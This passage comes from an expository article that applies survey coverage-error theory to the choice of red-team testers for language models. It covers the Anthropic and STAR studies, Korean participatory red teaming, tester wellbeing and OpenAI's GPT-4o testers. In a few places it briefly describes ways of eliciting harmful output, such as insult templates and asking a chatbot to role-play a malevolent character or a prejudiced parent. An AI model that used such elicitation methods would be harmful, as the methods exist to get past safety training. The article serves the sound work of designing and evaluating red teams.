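# Coverage error in the choice of red-team participants for language models

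## What coverage error is and how it applies to a red team

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail so that its owners can find the faults. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s for exercises that modelled how the Soviet Union would behave, and computer security later adopted it for simulated break-ins. A red team for a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, tries to get harmful or forbidden output, such as instructions for a weapon or somebody's private details. An input that gets such output past the model's safety training is called a jailbreak, and the share of attempts that succeed is the attack success rate. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, five by companies and one at a hacker convention, and found three kinds of team: hand-picked experts, crowds from online work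 platforms or live events, and other language models. The make-up of the team affected what it found. Crowdworkers, who had 30 to 50 minutes per task, mostly tried for harms that were quick to trigger, while experts had more time and explored risks in more detail.

Survey statisticians have long studied a related problem called coverage error, which results when some of the people a study is about had no chance of being in it.

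### Population, frame and roster

A survey's target population is everyone its results should describe. Suppose a pollster wants the opinions of a town's registered voters and picks names from the telephone directory. The voters are her target population, the directory is her sampling frame (the list she draws from), and the people she draws are her sample. Voters without a listed number are outside the frame, so she will not reach them however many calls she makes. This is called undercoverage. Directories also have the opposite fault, since a voter with two numbers has two chances of selection and some numbers belong to people who cannot vote.

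A crowdwork platform can play the same role as the directory. A company wants to know how its chatbot behaves with everyone who uses it, so it advertises a red-teaming task on a site where registered workers do small jobs for pay. The target population is the chatbot's users. The frame is the set of workers who have an account and can see the task, and the roster is the workers who actually take part. A user who has no account, or lives in a country the site does not serve, is outside the frame, like the voter with no listed number.

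In *Position*, a paper that applies survey methods to the human judgments behind AI models, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) note that workers on Amazon's platform Mechanical Turk are younger and poorer than Americans in general and less likely to live in the South. Of the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 22% were Filipino and another 22% Bangladeshi. These figures concern labelling, where workers judge texts or images, not red teaming. A lopsided pool makes a result wrong only if the missing people would have got different results.

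### Other errors that look similar

A roster's results can be wrong for several reasons, each with a different remedy. Sampling error comes from random selection. Two rosters of fifty people drawn at random from the same platform will get somewhat different results, and the differences shrink as the rosters grow. Nonresponse occurs when workers decline an invitation, and better pay or a reminder may change their minds. Coverage error comes from leaving out people who could never have received the invitation, so higher pay can't recruit them.

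Measurement error comes later, when someone records the wrong outcome, for instance by marking a workable recipe for a poison as harmless because she does not know the chemistry. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) split measurement error in labelling into the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the person judging it, and passing conditions such as tiredness. All of these errors occur among people who are already taking part, so they are a different problem from coverage error.

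On a crowdwork platform the categories blur somewhat, because workers select themselves for tasks and nobody knows how likely any one of them was to pick the red-teaming task. Feffer and colleagues are wrong to describe crowdsourcing as "randomly sampling the population", because the workers volunteered and came only from the platform's membership. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, point out that crowdwork platforms often recruit in the same way as opt-in surveys. They translate survey errors into labelling terms, calling coverage error "Missing Annotators" and separating it from the question of which available annotators to employ.

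An example from the 2024 paper shows how the two problems can occur together. Suppose researchers want to know how many American adults lack health insurance, and they hand out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms. People there are more likely to be insured, so the survey will overstate the share of adults who have insurance. Eckman and colleagues call this selection bias, a broad term for any link between taking part and what the survey measures. In narrower terms, adults who never visit a doctor during the study are outside the frame, and patients who decline the invitation are nonrespondents.

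### The bias formula

Coverage error has a simple formula. Let U be the share of the target population outside the frame. The true mean for the whole population is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

true mean = (1 − U) × covered mean + U × uncovered mean

Subtract this from the covered mean. Taking (1 − U) times the covered mean away from the covered mean leaves U times the covered mean, so

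covered mean − true mean = U × (covered mean − uncovered mean)

The left-hand side is the coverage error. For a red team, the means can be attack success rates.

In an invented example, one user in five is outside the frame, and attacks succeed 40% of the time for those users and 10% of the time for everyone else. The true success rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%, or 16%. Testing with a roster drawn from the frame will give a rate of about 10%. The formula gives the same gap: 0.2 × (10 − 40) = −6 percentage points.

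Adding testers from the same frame does not reduce coverage error. With 100 testers drawn at random from it, each making one attempt, the usual 95% confidence interval around a result of 10% runs from roughly 4% to 16%, so a cautious reader might still allow for the true rate. With 10,000 testers it runs from 9.4% to 10.6%. The larger sample gives the company a more precise estimate of the rate among people in the frame, which is not the rate in the population it wants to measure.

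The size of the error also depends on the unit, and these figures count each user equally. If the company wanted the rate per conversation instead, and the excluded fifth of users accounted for only a twentieth of conversations, U would be 5% and the error 1.5 points. Coverage error can also make the estimated rate too high, when the people outside the frame are worse at breaking the model than those inside it.

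Coverage error is large only when the group left out is a sizeable share of users and its results differ substantially from everyone else's. Leaving out 2% of users can shift a success rate by at most two percentage points, even if every attack works for them and none works for anybody else. Internet surveys, which leave out people who are offline, offer some evidence of this. Offline people were a small share of the population when the Pew Research Center (2015) compared its full sample with the web respondents alone. Only nine of 406 survey items moved by five points or more, and over two-thirds moved by one point or not at all.

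Gaia, Sala and Respi (2025), in *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe*, stress that coverage bias is specific to a frame, a population and a statistic. In their European data from 2010 to 2019, the bias was larger for age, education and life satisfaction and negligible for some other variables. They also cite a 2023 American study by Dutwin and Buskirk. The offline group was under 10% of the population, yet an internet-only survey would have had biases of up to 9% on several measures. (If those were percentage points, the formula for coverage bias would require a gap of at least 90 points between the groups, so they are probably relative to the size of the estimate.) An Australian study found mostly minor differences.

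So a platform roster could be adequate for measuring how often a model leaks personal data but produce a quite inaccurate estimate of how often the model gives dangerous medical advice. It is hard to tell which estimates are accurate. Pew could calculate its coverage error because it had also surveyed people outside the web group. A company that recruits from one platform has no mean for the people outside it to put into the formula, and without outside evidence it can only assume one.

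### Users, people harmed by outputs, and attackers

Someone has to choose the target population before calculating coverage error. For a language model, there are at least three candidates.

One population is the model's users, most of whom want nothing harmful but may still come across harmful output. Another is the people harmed by the outputs, who may not be users. For example, a chatbot may invent a criminal record for a man who has never used it. A third is attackers, who want the forbidden output and will work to get it.

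Survey methodologists have noticed part of the ambiguity. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter acknowledge in a footnote that they gloss over whether "population" means the people who regularly use the models or the people the models affect, and they leave the question to later work. Two years later, the short course still presented the target population for data labelling as an open question. Understandably, neither discussion covers attackers, since both are about labelling.

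The same roster can cover one of these populations and miss another. Thirty security professionals hired through a consultancy, for example, may represent technically skilled attackers quite well, a fraudster with no technical training less well, and a fifteen-year-old asking about crash diets hardly at all. A crowdwork roster, such as the one Anthropic recruited in the United States in 2022, is closer to ordinary users and probably further from determined criminals. In the formula, the same roster therefore has a different value of U for each target population.

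People harmed by a model's outputs often know how to recognise harm but not how to cause it. A tester from outside a minority may mistake a coded insult for a harmless phrase. For this population, who judges the outputs may matter more than who writes the prompts, so a company that recruits a wide range of testers has only partly addressed the problem if its judges come from a narrow group.

Red teaming tends to focus on attackers, partly because of its origins. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* that the field inherited from security the picture of a malicious actor trying to break the system, and that this picture draws attention away from slower harms, such as a model that reinforces racial stereotypes or marginalises a dialect. A roster recruited to imitate attackers may suit that purpose, but it cannot support a claim about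 how the model treats the public.

### Estimating a rate and searching for failures

The discussion so far has been about estimating how often a model fails. Much red teaming is instead a search for unknown failures, so that the developer can fix them. The two tasks call for different rosters of participants.

For an estimate, each group should count in proportion to its size, but a search benefits from including extra people from groups that might find something new. If 1% of users speak a certain language, a proportionate roster of 200 includes two of them, while thirty might be better for a search. The 2026 short course similarly contrasts two meanings of "representative". Survey researchers sample rare groups in proportion to get an unbiased figure for the population, while machine-learning researchers oversample them so that a model has enough examples of each kind to learn from.

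Undercoverage damages a search in its own way. Suppose each tester has a probability p of hitting on some particular failure. The chance that at least one of n independent testers finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The company in the earlier example has a fifth of its users outside the frame. If one in 200 of those excluded users would hit a failure that nobody inside the frame would, perhaps because triggering it takes a regional slang word for a drug, then p across all users is 0.2 × 0.005, or one in a thousand. A thousand testers drawn at random from all users would have a 63% chance of finding the failure, and 5,000 would have a chance above 99%. For testers from the platform, p is zero, so the chance of finding it is zero for every n.

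In practice, the chance of finding the failure is often very small rather than zero, because testers can read up on slang, use a translation program or stumble on the word. The cases where the chance really is close to zero are the worrying ones, since the results would not reveal them. Leaving out just 2% of users can hide a failure completely, even if it barely changes an estimated rate.

Many people who do red teaming would say that survey theory has little to do with it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or reuse red-teaming datasets. Twenty saw red teaming as exploration or search, and the other two saw it as a classification task, close to detecting hate speech. One of the 20 called it "a very hard exploration problem", because a prompt can be any combination of text. On this view, a red team wants varied prompts and successful attacks, and it doesn't matter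 whether the prompts or the people who write them represent anybody.

The objection is partly right. A jailbreak that works is a fault in the model, however unusual the person who found it. Feffer and colleagues also repeat an older warning from the security literature that red teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about vulnerabilities.

The objection does not cover failures that a team did not find. Concluding that "the model does not do this" because "our testers could not get the model to do this" means generalising to attempts nobody made, and how far that holds depends on which attempts were possible. In that sense a search also has a frame, which consists of the prompts that the people on the roster, or the program generating prompts for them, could have produced. Using a program does not avoid the problem. Feffer and colleagues observe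 that automated red teaming relies on classifiers trained on existing datasets, which cover only certain types of offensive reply.

The interviewees use the word "coverage" themselves, but they apply it to prompts. One of them described the aim as trying to "cover the whole space of possible queries". A researcher can check only how much the collected prompts differ from one another, and a very diverse collection may still contain nothing that a Bangladeshi garment worker would think to type. The interviewees also favour the attack success rate as a measure, which is a proportion whose denominator somebody chose. A company that publishes this rate as a fact about the model is again making an estimate.

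The interview study has its own sampling frame, because the researchers found candidates mainly through public datasets and code repositories. Fifteen of the 22 participants were PhD students and three came from industry, so the 20-to-2 split is weak evidence about red teams inside companies, where much of the work is confidential.

A red team that only wants to search for failures can still describe its frame. Feffer and colleagues propose questions for organisers to answer beforehand, including questions about the criteria for including or excluding members and the team's possible blind spots. They also want reports to name the significant risk areas that the team knowingly did not examine. Survey agencies have a similar duty to say whom their frame omits.

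### What survey methodologists have said about AI data

Survey methodologists have applied these ideas to AI, though mainly to the people who label training and feedback data. Eckman and colleagues make the fullest argument in a 2024 paper. They argue that labels suffer from selection bias when how likely people are to take on the work is correlated with how likely they are to give a certain label. In their example, a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes is more likely than others to accept a job labelling photographs of bike-lane violations, and more likely to see a violation in a doubtful photograph. They also cite studies in which labellers' age and education affected whether they saw Wikipedia comments as attacks, and in which conservative labellers were less likely to flag anti-Black language.

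The argument also applies to a red team if one replaces "gives a certain label" with "finds a certain failure". People who enjoy breaking software are more likely to volunteer and to find failures, so a team of volunteers could overstate how often ordinary users encounter them. The absence of some people from the frame could bias the result in another direction. The two errors may partly cancel, but they can't be relied on to do so.

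Eckman, Plank and Kreuter consider three remedies: recruiting a more diverse pool, training labellers so that their backgrounds affect their answers less, and weighting the results. Training suits a red team badly, because a team has several testers so that they will think of different things to try. Recruitment is the obvious remedy, but the researchers doubt that it will work for labelling because many people have no interest in the job. Weighting is the remaining option. It is cheap, and some of the same researchers have since tested it.

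In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) started with 3,000 tweets that people had already rated for offensive language and hate speech. They used the ratings to simulate a population in which half the raters were more likely than the other half to see offence. They then trained classifiers on labels from a balanced pool and from pools in which the less sensitive group made up two-thirds or three-quarters of the raters. For offensive language, models trained on the unbalanced pools predicted probabilities further from the share of people who had called a tweet offensive, and this error grew as the difference between the groups increased. Accuracy at classifying tweets as offensive or not hardly changed. An unbalanced roster may therefore not show up in a pass-or-fail score, though this evidence comes from a simplified simulation.

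Their repair works by strata. A stratum is a subgroup that researchers handle separately, such as speakers of one language, and each person in it gets the weight

weight = stratum's share of the population ÷ stratum's share of the pool

The researchers applied the weights by copying labels from the under-represented raters until the proportions matched. This restored the predicted probabilities for offensive language. For hate speech, which was rarer in the data, it did not clearly help on the full set of tweets but helped somewhat on the ambiguous ones.

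The same weights would correct the company's estimate in the earlier example if its roster had included a few of the missing users. Suppose they are 20% of the population and 5% of the roster. Each of them gets a weight of 0.20 ÷ 0.05, or 4, everyone else gets 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84, and the weighted success rate is the true 16%. This assumes that the few who took part resemble the rest of their stratum, which self-selection makes doubtful. In a roster of 200, it also means that ten people represent a fifth of all users. If the roster has none of them, their pool share is zero and the weight is undefined, so no adjustment can bring the stratum back into the estimate until the company recruits some of its members.

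## Two groups of American testers: Anthropic in 2022 and Google DeepMind's STAR in 2024

Very few red-teaming reports describe who the testers were, but Anthropic's 2022 report and Google DeepMind's 2024 report on STAR both do. Both companies recruited only people living in the United States. Anthropic let its testers choose what kind of harm to try to draw out of the chatbot, while Google DeepMind told its testers which rule to make the chatbot break and, for some rules, which group of people to target.

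### Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic recruited 307 testers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. They made 38,961 attacks on the company's language models. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) published the attacks and a detailed account of the method in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. The record of the testers is still useful, although the models are long obsolete.

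Each tester chatted with an AI assistant, usually for one to four turns. At every turn she saw two replies and chose the more harmful one, and at the end she rated her success from 0 to 4. Anthropic asked testers to "make the AI behave badly" and suggested some topics, but let them decide what counted as harmful. It mainly wanted to compare models of three sizes and four types, which it assigned to testers at random. Among models trained on human feedback, larger ones were harder to attack, while the other types showed no such trend.

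Only 115 of the 324 testers answered the demographic survey. None of them was aged 18 to 24, two were 65 or older, and one was Hispanic. Ganguli and colleagues report that 66% had at least a college degree, against 32.9% of Americans, and that 79% were white, against 75.8%. But in their table, 81.7% of respondents were white, and the education counts work out to 64% with at least a college degree.

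Nearly a fifth of Americans are Hispanic, so a representative group of 115 would include about twenty Hispanic people. Part of the shortfall may come from how the form recorded ethnicity. The ethnicity counts add up to 115, which suggests that each respondent appears under only one heading. If so, a Hispanic woman who also considers herself white would have had to choose between the two.

The bigger difficulty is that 209 testers did not answer the survey. White people could have been from 29% to 94% of the full roster, depending on the race of those 209. The absence of young adults could likewise be due to undercoverage, if the platforms had few to offer, or to nonresponse, if young testers skipped the survey.

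Even a complete survey would not have shown whether testers' backgrounds affected their attacks. Ganguli and colleagues explain that they could not link the two because they had collected the data anonymously. The published file gives each worker a number, so readers can see which attacks came from the same person but not, for example, how old that person was. Anonymity appeals to people who are asked to write offensive things, but it also rules out weighting, because nobody knows which attacks came from which group.

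### Fifty people made most of the attacks

About 50 of the workers made about 80% of the attacks. That is more than 600 attacks each, against fewer than 30 each for the other 274. One way to express the imbalance is to calculate how many equally active people would produce the same concentration:

effective number = 1 ÷ (sum of the squared shares)

If all 324 had made the same number of attacks, the answer would be 324. Suppose instead that output was equal only within each group. Each of the 50 then made 1.6% of the attacks, and each of the 274 made about 0.073%. The squared shares add up to

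50 × 0.016² + 274 × 0.00073² ≈ 0.01295

and one divided by 0.01295 is about 77. In terms of activity, the roster of 324 therefore counts as roughly 77 people. Output was surely not equal within each group, and any further inequality would lower the number, so 77 is a generous estimate.

The survey counted people rather than attacks, so it is a poor guide to who produced the data. Possibly, none of the 50 most active workers answered it.

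The pay scheme probably contributed to the concentration. Workers on Mechanical Turk received between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some used a template, "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y", and changed only X and Y. A worker could produce hundreds of attacks this way without looking for a new kind of failure.

This concentration did little damage to the company's main purpose, which was to compare language models. Ganguli and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences in the workers' ability, and the comparison held up. The concentration matters more if someone treats the dataset as a broad search, because 600 attacks by one person are far from independent.

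Anthropic's own staff, testing informally, found a successful type of attack that was absent from the published data, which is direct evidence that the search was incomplete. They asked the model to play a malevolent character, and it produced offensive output. The crowdworkers also made no attacks involving computer code, although the models' training data included code. Some workers asked for bomb-making instructions, but the researchers weren't sure these workers knew enough to tell whether the answers would work.

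The instructions may have contributed as much to these gaps as the roster did. Ganguli and colleagues say they could have mentioned code in the instructions but chose not to, because they wanted to encourage creativity. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and rewrote them to name a harm broadly, fairly specifically or very specifically. They then had a language model follow each version, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Broad and very specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions with examples also produced more, while those that defined the harm produced fewer. Because the attackers were programs, the size of the effect on people is unknown. Still, a company that changes its roster and its instructions together will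 struggle to tell which change affected the results.

Asking testers to judge their own success is also a problem. When three reviewers reread a sample of 1,000 attacks, their agreement with the original testers and with one another was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Background may explain some of the disagreement. *PluriHarms* (2026), a study of how people rate harmful content, found that more educated, male or liberal raters tended to give lower harm ratings. If Anthropic's testers as a whole were as highly educated as those who answered its survey, they may have failed to flag some outputs that other Americans would have called harmful.

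### How STAR steered its testers

Google DeepMind tried to control both the topics and the judging with a method called STAR (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, *STAR*, 2024). In January 2024, 225 people spent 1,614 hours red teaming a proprietary chatbot and produced 8,360 conversations. Judging the results took another 1,622 hours. Some people did both jobs, and 313 people took part in total.

It was a more varied group than Anthropic's, at least as far as the surveys show:

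| | Anthropic, 2022 | STAR, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | 115 | 313 |
| White | 81.7% | 55.3% |
| Black | 8.7% | 24.3% |
| Hispanic | 0.9% | 12.8% |
| Asian | 2.6% | 7.3% |
| Female | 52.2% | 56.2% |
| Aged 18 to 24 | 0% | 14.4% |
| Aged 65 or older | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The STAR figures include both testers and raters. About a tenth gave no details, and people could choose more than one ethnicity. Older people were still almost entirely absent. People outside the United States were too, for what Weidinger and colleagues call logistical reasons, and all the attacks were in English.

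For each conversation, a program filled in a template with up to five parameters. It set the rule that the tester should make the chatbot break, how aggressive she should be (low, medium or high) and the kind of use she should imitate, such as looking something up. She could choose her own topic but had to commit to it before starting. If the rule concerned hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the program also picked one of 15 groups to target: four racial groups, three genders, and the eight combinations of race with male or female. For example, a tester might have to coax the chatbot into a stereotype about Asian women while pretending to look up facts.

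Because the program chose the values at random, the researchers could compare them afterwards, as in an experiment. The chatbot was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped output about one race than another, or about one gender than another. But some combinations of race and gender did make a difference. For example, the chatbot was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. If testers had chosen their own targets, they might not have produced enough conversations about each combination to show this.

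To see which topics the instructions had led people to cover, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: STAR, Anthropic's dataset, a 2023 public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON, and conversations that ordinary users of a proprietary chatbot had flagged as bad. A program sorted them by similarity into 20 clusters, which the researchers labelled. A quarter of the STAR conversations fell into a cluster about gender and race bias, compared with 4% of Anthropic's. Requests for help with malicious acts made up 21% of Anthropic's sample and 1% of STAR's.

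So the instructions moved people towards the intended topics. It is less clear whether they widened the search, because the paper says in one place that STAR's conversations showed low clustering compared with the other exercises, and in another that the clustering was similar. Advice and recommendations accounted for 30% of the conversations that users flagged, but only about 1% of STAR's and 0.5% of Anthropic's. A cluster about software and image analysis contained 426 flagged conversations, but only one of Anthropic's and none of STAR's. The comparison is rough, because the conversations involved different chatbots and STAR's testers could not upload files. Even so, both groups of testers spent little time on the things that users most often complained about.

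Recruitment also limited the steering. STAR had members of each group judge the attacks on that group, but the researchers couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they had planned, so attacks on those groups fell short of the target. A program can generate any number of instructions about a group, but this design also requires recruiting members of that group to judge the answers.

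### How in-group and out-group raters differed

Demographic matching means assigning people to content about their own group. In STAR, members of the targeted group are the in-group and everyone else is the out-group. Two raters judged each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another judgment. Medical professionals judged the medical conversations and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. Such expertise is unusual in red teaming, and none of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically for it.

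For comparison, the researchers gave some of the hate speech and stereotype conversations to out-group raters. In the text, Weidinger and colleagues report that in-group raters thought the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases and out-group raters in 30%. Their tables give 45% against 38% or 39%, so the 30% looks like a slip. Even 39% is odd, because the same table gives an out-group figure of 41% for both hate speech and stereotypes, and an average of the two can't be lower than both. If the combined figure were 41%, the gap would be four points instead of fifteen.

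For hate speech, in-group raters saw a violation in 50% of cases and out-group raters in 41%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 17% of the conversations had raters of both kinds, so the two groups were mostly judging different material.

In-group and out-group raters also gave different written reasons. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Out-group raters seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to contradict something offensive the user had said, and more likely to excuse an answer because it came with a disclaimer. These impressions come from reading a sample, but they suggest that the two groups applied somewhat different standards and did not differ only in strictness.

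In-group raters are not always stricter than out-group raters. For *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), 828 Americans rated 6,822 mostly artificial social media posts about eight groups. In-group and out-group raters disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, and out-group raters saw more toxicity overall. They also saw more in posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but in posts about Asians they more often missed harm that Asian raters saw. A company that matches its raters to the groups being discussed should therefore expect its failure rate to change, but it can't assume that the rate will go up.

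Differences between groups also do not always come from people recognising attacks on themselves. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, women gave higher harm ratings than men. To test whether this was because many of the images depicted women in sexual or gender-related ways, the researchers removed 350 such image pairs. The result did not support that explanation. Some differences that look like inside knowledge may instead reflect more general differences in how people judge harm.

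### Whether matched testers find more failures

All of this concerns people judging existing conversations. A separate claim is that members of a group are better than outsiders at provoking harmful output about that group. This is plausible because people often know the insults and stereotypes aimed at them better than outsiders do. Weidinger and colleagues expected attacks by members of the targeted group to resemble those of real malicious users more closely. They tested the claim by assigning half of the attacks on each group to in-group testers and half to out-group testers.

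In-group and out-group testers did not differ significantly. In-group testers got the chatbot to break some rule in 41% of attempts, against 35% for out-group testers (p = 0.10). For the rule they were supposed to target, the in-group did slightly worse, at 26% against 29% (p = 0.30). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference, so neither result is strong evidence that the groups differ.

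However, the test wasn't precise enough to settle the question. Calculated from the p-values, the plausible range for the in-group's true advantage is −1 to 13 percentage points for breaking any rule and about −9 to 3 for breaking the targeted rule. Matching could still have a modest benefit, but the large advantage that people sometimes assume is unlikely, at least for this chatbot and these groups.

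A success rate may also be the wrong measure. Two groups could each succeed 30% of the time but find entirely different failures, and a company would then want both. Someone could check this by sorting the successful attacks into distinct failures and counting those that only the in-group found. STAR's design would allow this, because the researchers know which testers belonged to the group they were attacking. Until someone does it, STAR provides much stronger support for matching raters, at least for hate speech, than for matching testers.

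### People red-teaming stereotypes about themselves

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied matched testers more closely, in South Korea. They examined prejudice against students and graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, which Koreans disparagingly call *jibangdae*. Employers, parents and potential spouses may treat a degree from such a university as a sign of inferiority, and many people consider this a fair judgment of merit.

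The researchers advertised on two online forums and chose 20 of the 117 people who were interested. After a short lesson on AI bias, each person spent 45 minutes trying to get a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to say something prejudiced about *jibangdae*. They could adapt ready-made attack templates. They made 82 attacks, and by their own judgment 52 were successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

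Many of the attacks drew on personal experience. A private tutor had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only tutors from prestigious universities. He asked the chatbot to imagine one of these parents interviewing a *jibangdae* graduate and then gossiping about him to a friend. The chatbot added that the graduate was shabby and lacked confidence. Participants also objected to answers that an outsider might have accepted. They consistently rated replies as harmful when these treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised graduates to overcome it by their own efforts.

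Participants believed that outsiders would have missed such things, and they may be right. But nobody from a prestigious university tried the same task, so we can't tell which failures only *jibangdae* graduates would have found. The templates make this even harder to judge, because they came from existing red-teaming methods and would presumably have helped anyone. Kim and colleagues cite STAR as evidence for expertise gained from experience, but the result they cite is about rating conversations. STAR's comparison found no clear advantage in provoking failures.

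The study could better measure the work's effect on the testers, who filled in psychological questionnaires before and after. Their distress rose by an average of 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, which psychologists consider a large effect, and their negative emotions rose almost as much. They also became more conscious of the stigma (0.71 on the same scale) and thought less well of their group and its standing (0.47). Their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly.

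Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heart, and others felt hurt or ashamed. Several took the chatbot's answers as a summary of what Korean society secretly thought. "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one of them said. Yet most looked back on the task positively, and 14 wanted more time. One woman said the answers had saddened her but she was proud of having succeeded. The study had no control group or later follow-up, so it is unclear how much of the distress came from seeing one's own group attacked and how long it lasted.

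### The psychological cost of red teaming

Anthropic had reported a much happier experience, but on thin evidence. Its well-being survey covered only the people who reviewed attacks and consisted of 49 responses from 15 freelancers. On a scale from 0 to 4, their average rating was 0.31 for feeling upset and 1.73 for feeling attentive. The survey was optional, and the researchers sent it through a chat channel they also used to supervise the work. Reviewers who disliked the job had less reason to stay and answer. About the crowdworkers who wrote the attacks, Ganguli and colleagues say only that surveys and informal feedback showed they enjoyed the task.

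Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, doubt that this experience is typical. They argue that red teaming carries a particular risk because testers help create the disturbing material instead of just reading it. A tester may have to imitate a white supremacist for an afternoon and then record how well the attempt worked. This can cause moral injury, meaning guilt or shame about violating one's own values. Pendse and colleagues suggest that the working habits of actors, therapists and conflict photographers might help testers.

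Direct evidence on red teamers is still limited. Pendse and colleagues rely partly on *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 67 people working with harmful content and interviewed 22. Only nine survey respondents and seven interviewees did any red teaming, and most of them also worked as moderators or data labellers. Their accounts show that the harm can occur, but not how common it is.

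Matching may concentrate the burden on the people who already suffer most from the prejudice. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can easily become exploitative, and that companies may lean unfairly on their minority employees. This concern is stronger when the benefit of matching is uncertain. If in-group members are mainly better at judging hate speech, a company could ask them to rate conversations and leave more of the provoking to others. Rating still involves reading unpleasant abuse about oneself, but not writing it.

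Protecting testers can create gaps in coverage. Kim and colleagues excluded seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, such as disturbed sleep or emotional numbness. This sensible precaution left out some of the people whom the prejudice may have hurt most. Anthropic encouraged its testers to avoid any topic they found too upsetting, and child abuse, self-harm and sexual exploitation were among the less common subjects in the attacks that reviewers labelled. Assigning topics, as STAR did, makes such gaps less likely, though testers still need to be able to refuse. If organisers record the refusals, they will know which topics need another tester.

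## Recruiting by country and language: OpenAI's GPT-4o testers, DEF CON and Singapore's regional challenge

Three red-teaming efforts recruited their testers in different ways. OpenAI took applications from experts around the world and picked the ones it needed. The organisers of a 2023 event at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, admitted people from a queue. Singapore's government asked an institute in each of nine Asian countries to help it find a small group of testers.

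### OpenAI's list of experts

OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. At first it recruited them before each major release, but in 2023 it set up a standing list called the Red Teaming Network. OpenAI (2023) invited applications from anywhere in the world and named 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, child safety, persuasion and linguistics. It looked for demonstrated expertise, a passion for AI safety, no conflicts of interest, people from under-represented groups and fluency in more than one language. Technical ability was optional. Applications closed on 1 December 2023. OpenAI pays members for each project, usually requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and may need as little as five hours of their time in a year.

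The sampling frame consists of people who saw an announcement in English, considered themselves experts, applied and were accepted. OpenAI then chooses the members who suit each project, so a place on the list does not guarantee any testing.

OpenAI chooses its testers based on threat modelling, which Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) define in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* as a structured way of identifying, analysing and prioritising risks. Before red teaming starts, OpenAI's staff consider early test results, past problems with the company's content rules and the ways people will probably use the product. Ideally they attach a question to each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Then they look for people who can answer it. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the possibility of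 the model seeking power. For DALL-E 3, misleading or biased images mattered more, so OpenAI needed people with different experience.

In survey terms, threat modelling defines the strata. A language gets its own testers only if someone at OpenAI has thought of a reason to test it. Ahmad and colleagues note that outside testers can later broaden the areas that staff have chosen, but speakers of a missing language are the most likely to notice its absence, and they may not be among the testers.

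### Forty-five languages and a hundred people

OpenAI gave external testers access to successive versions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that could process and produce speech as well as text, for several months before its release. According to the company's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), there were more than 100 testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and represented "geographic backgrounds of 29 countries".

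If each of the 100 testers spoke one language, the 45 languages had only about two testers each on average. More realistically, if all 100 spoke English and one other language, the other 44 languages would have had an average of 2.3 speakers each. Most would probably have had fewer, since widely spoken languages such as Spanish would have had more than their share. A few polyglots could also have raised the number of languages without adding many people.

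Two testers are not enough for a thorough search. If one speaker in ten would come across a particular failure, two speakers have a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of finding it. A 90% chance requires 22 speakers.

Even two may be too high, because OpenAI counted the languages its testers spoke, not the languages they tested in. A Hungarian chemist hired to ask about nerve agents could have worked entirely in English and still added Hungarian to the total. OpenAI doesn't report hours of testing per language. "Geographic background" is also vague, since it could describe someone who left Kenya at the age of six. OpenAI doesn't list the languages or countries either, so outsiders can't work out which users the roster missed.

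OpenAI has since published even less about its testers in its summaries. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September 2026, mentions internal and external jailbreak testing and difficult requests from human red teaming. It gives no number of testers, languages or countries. Ahmad and colleagues had listed testers' backgrounds among the details a developer might choose to disclose.

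### The open event at DEF CON in 2023

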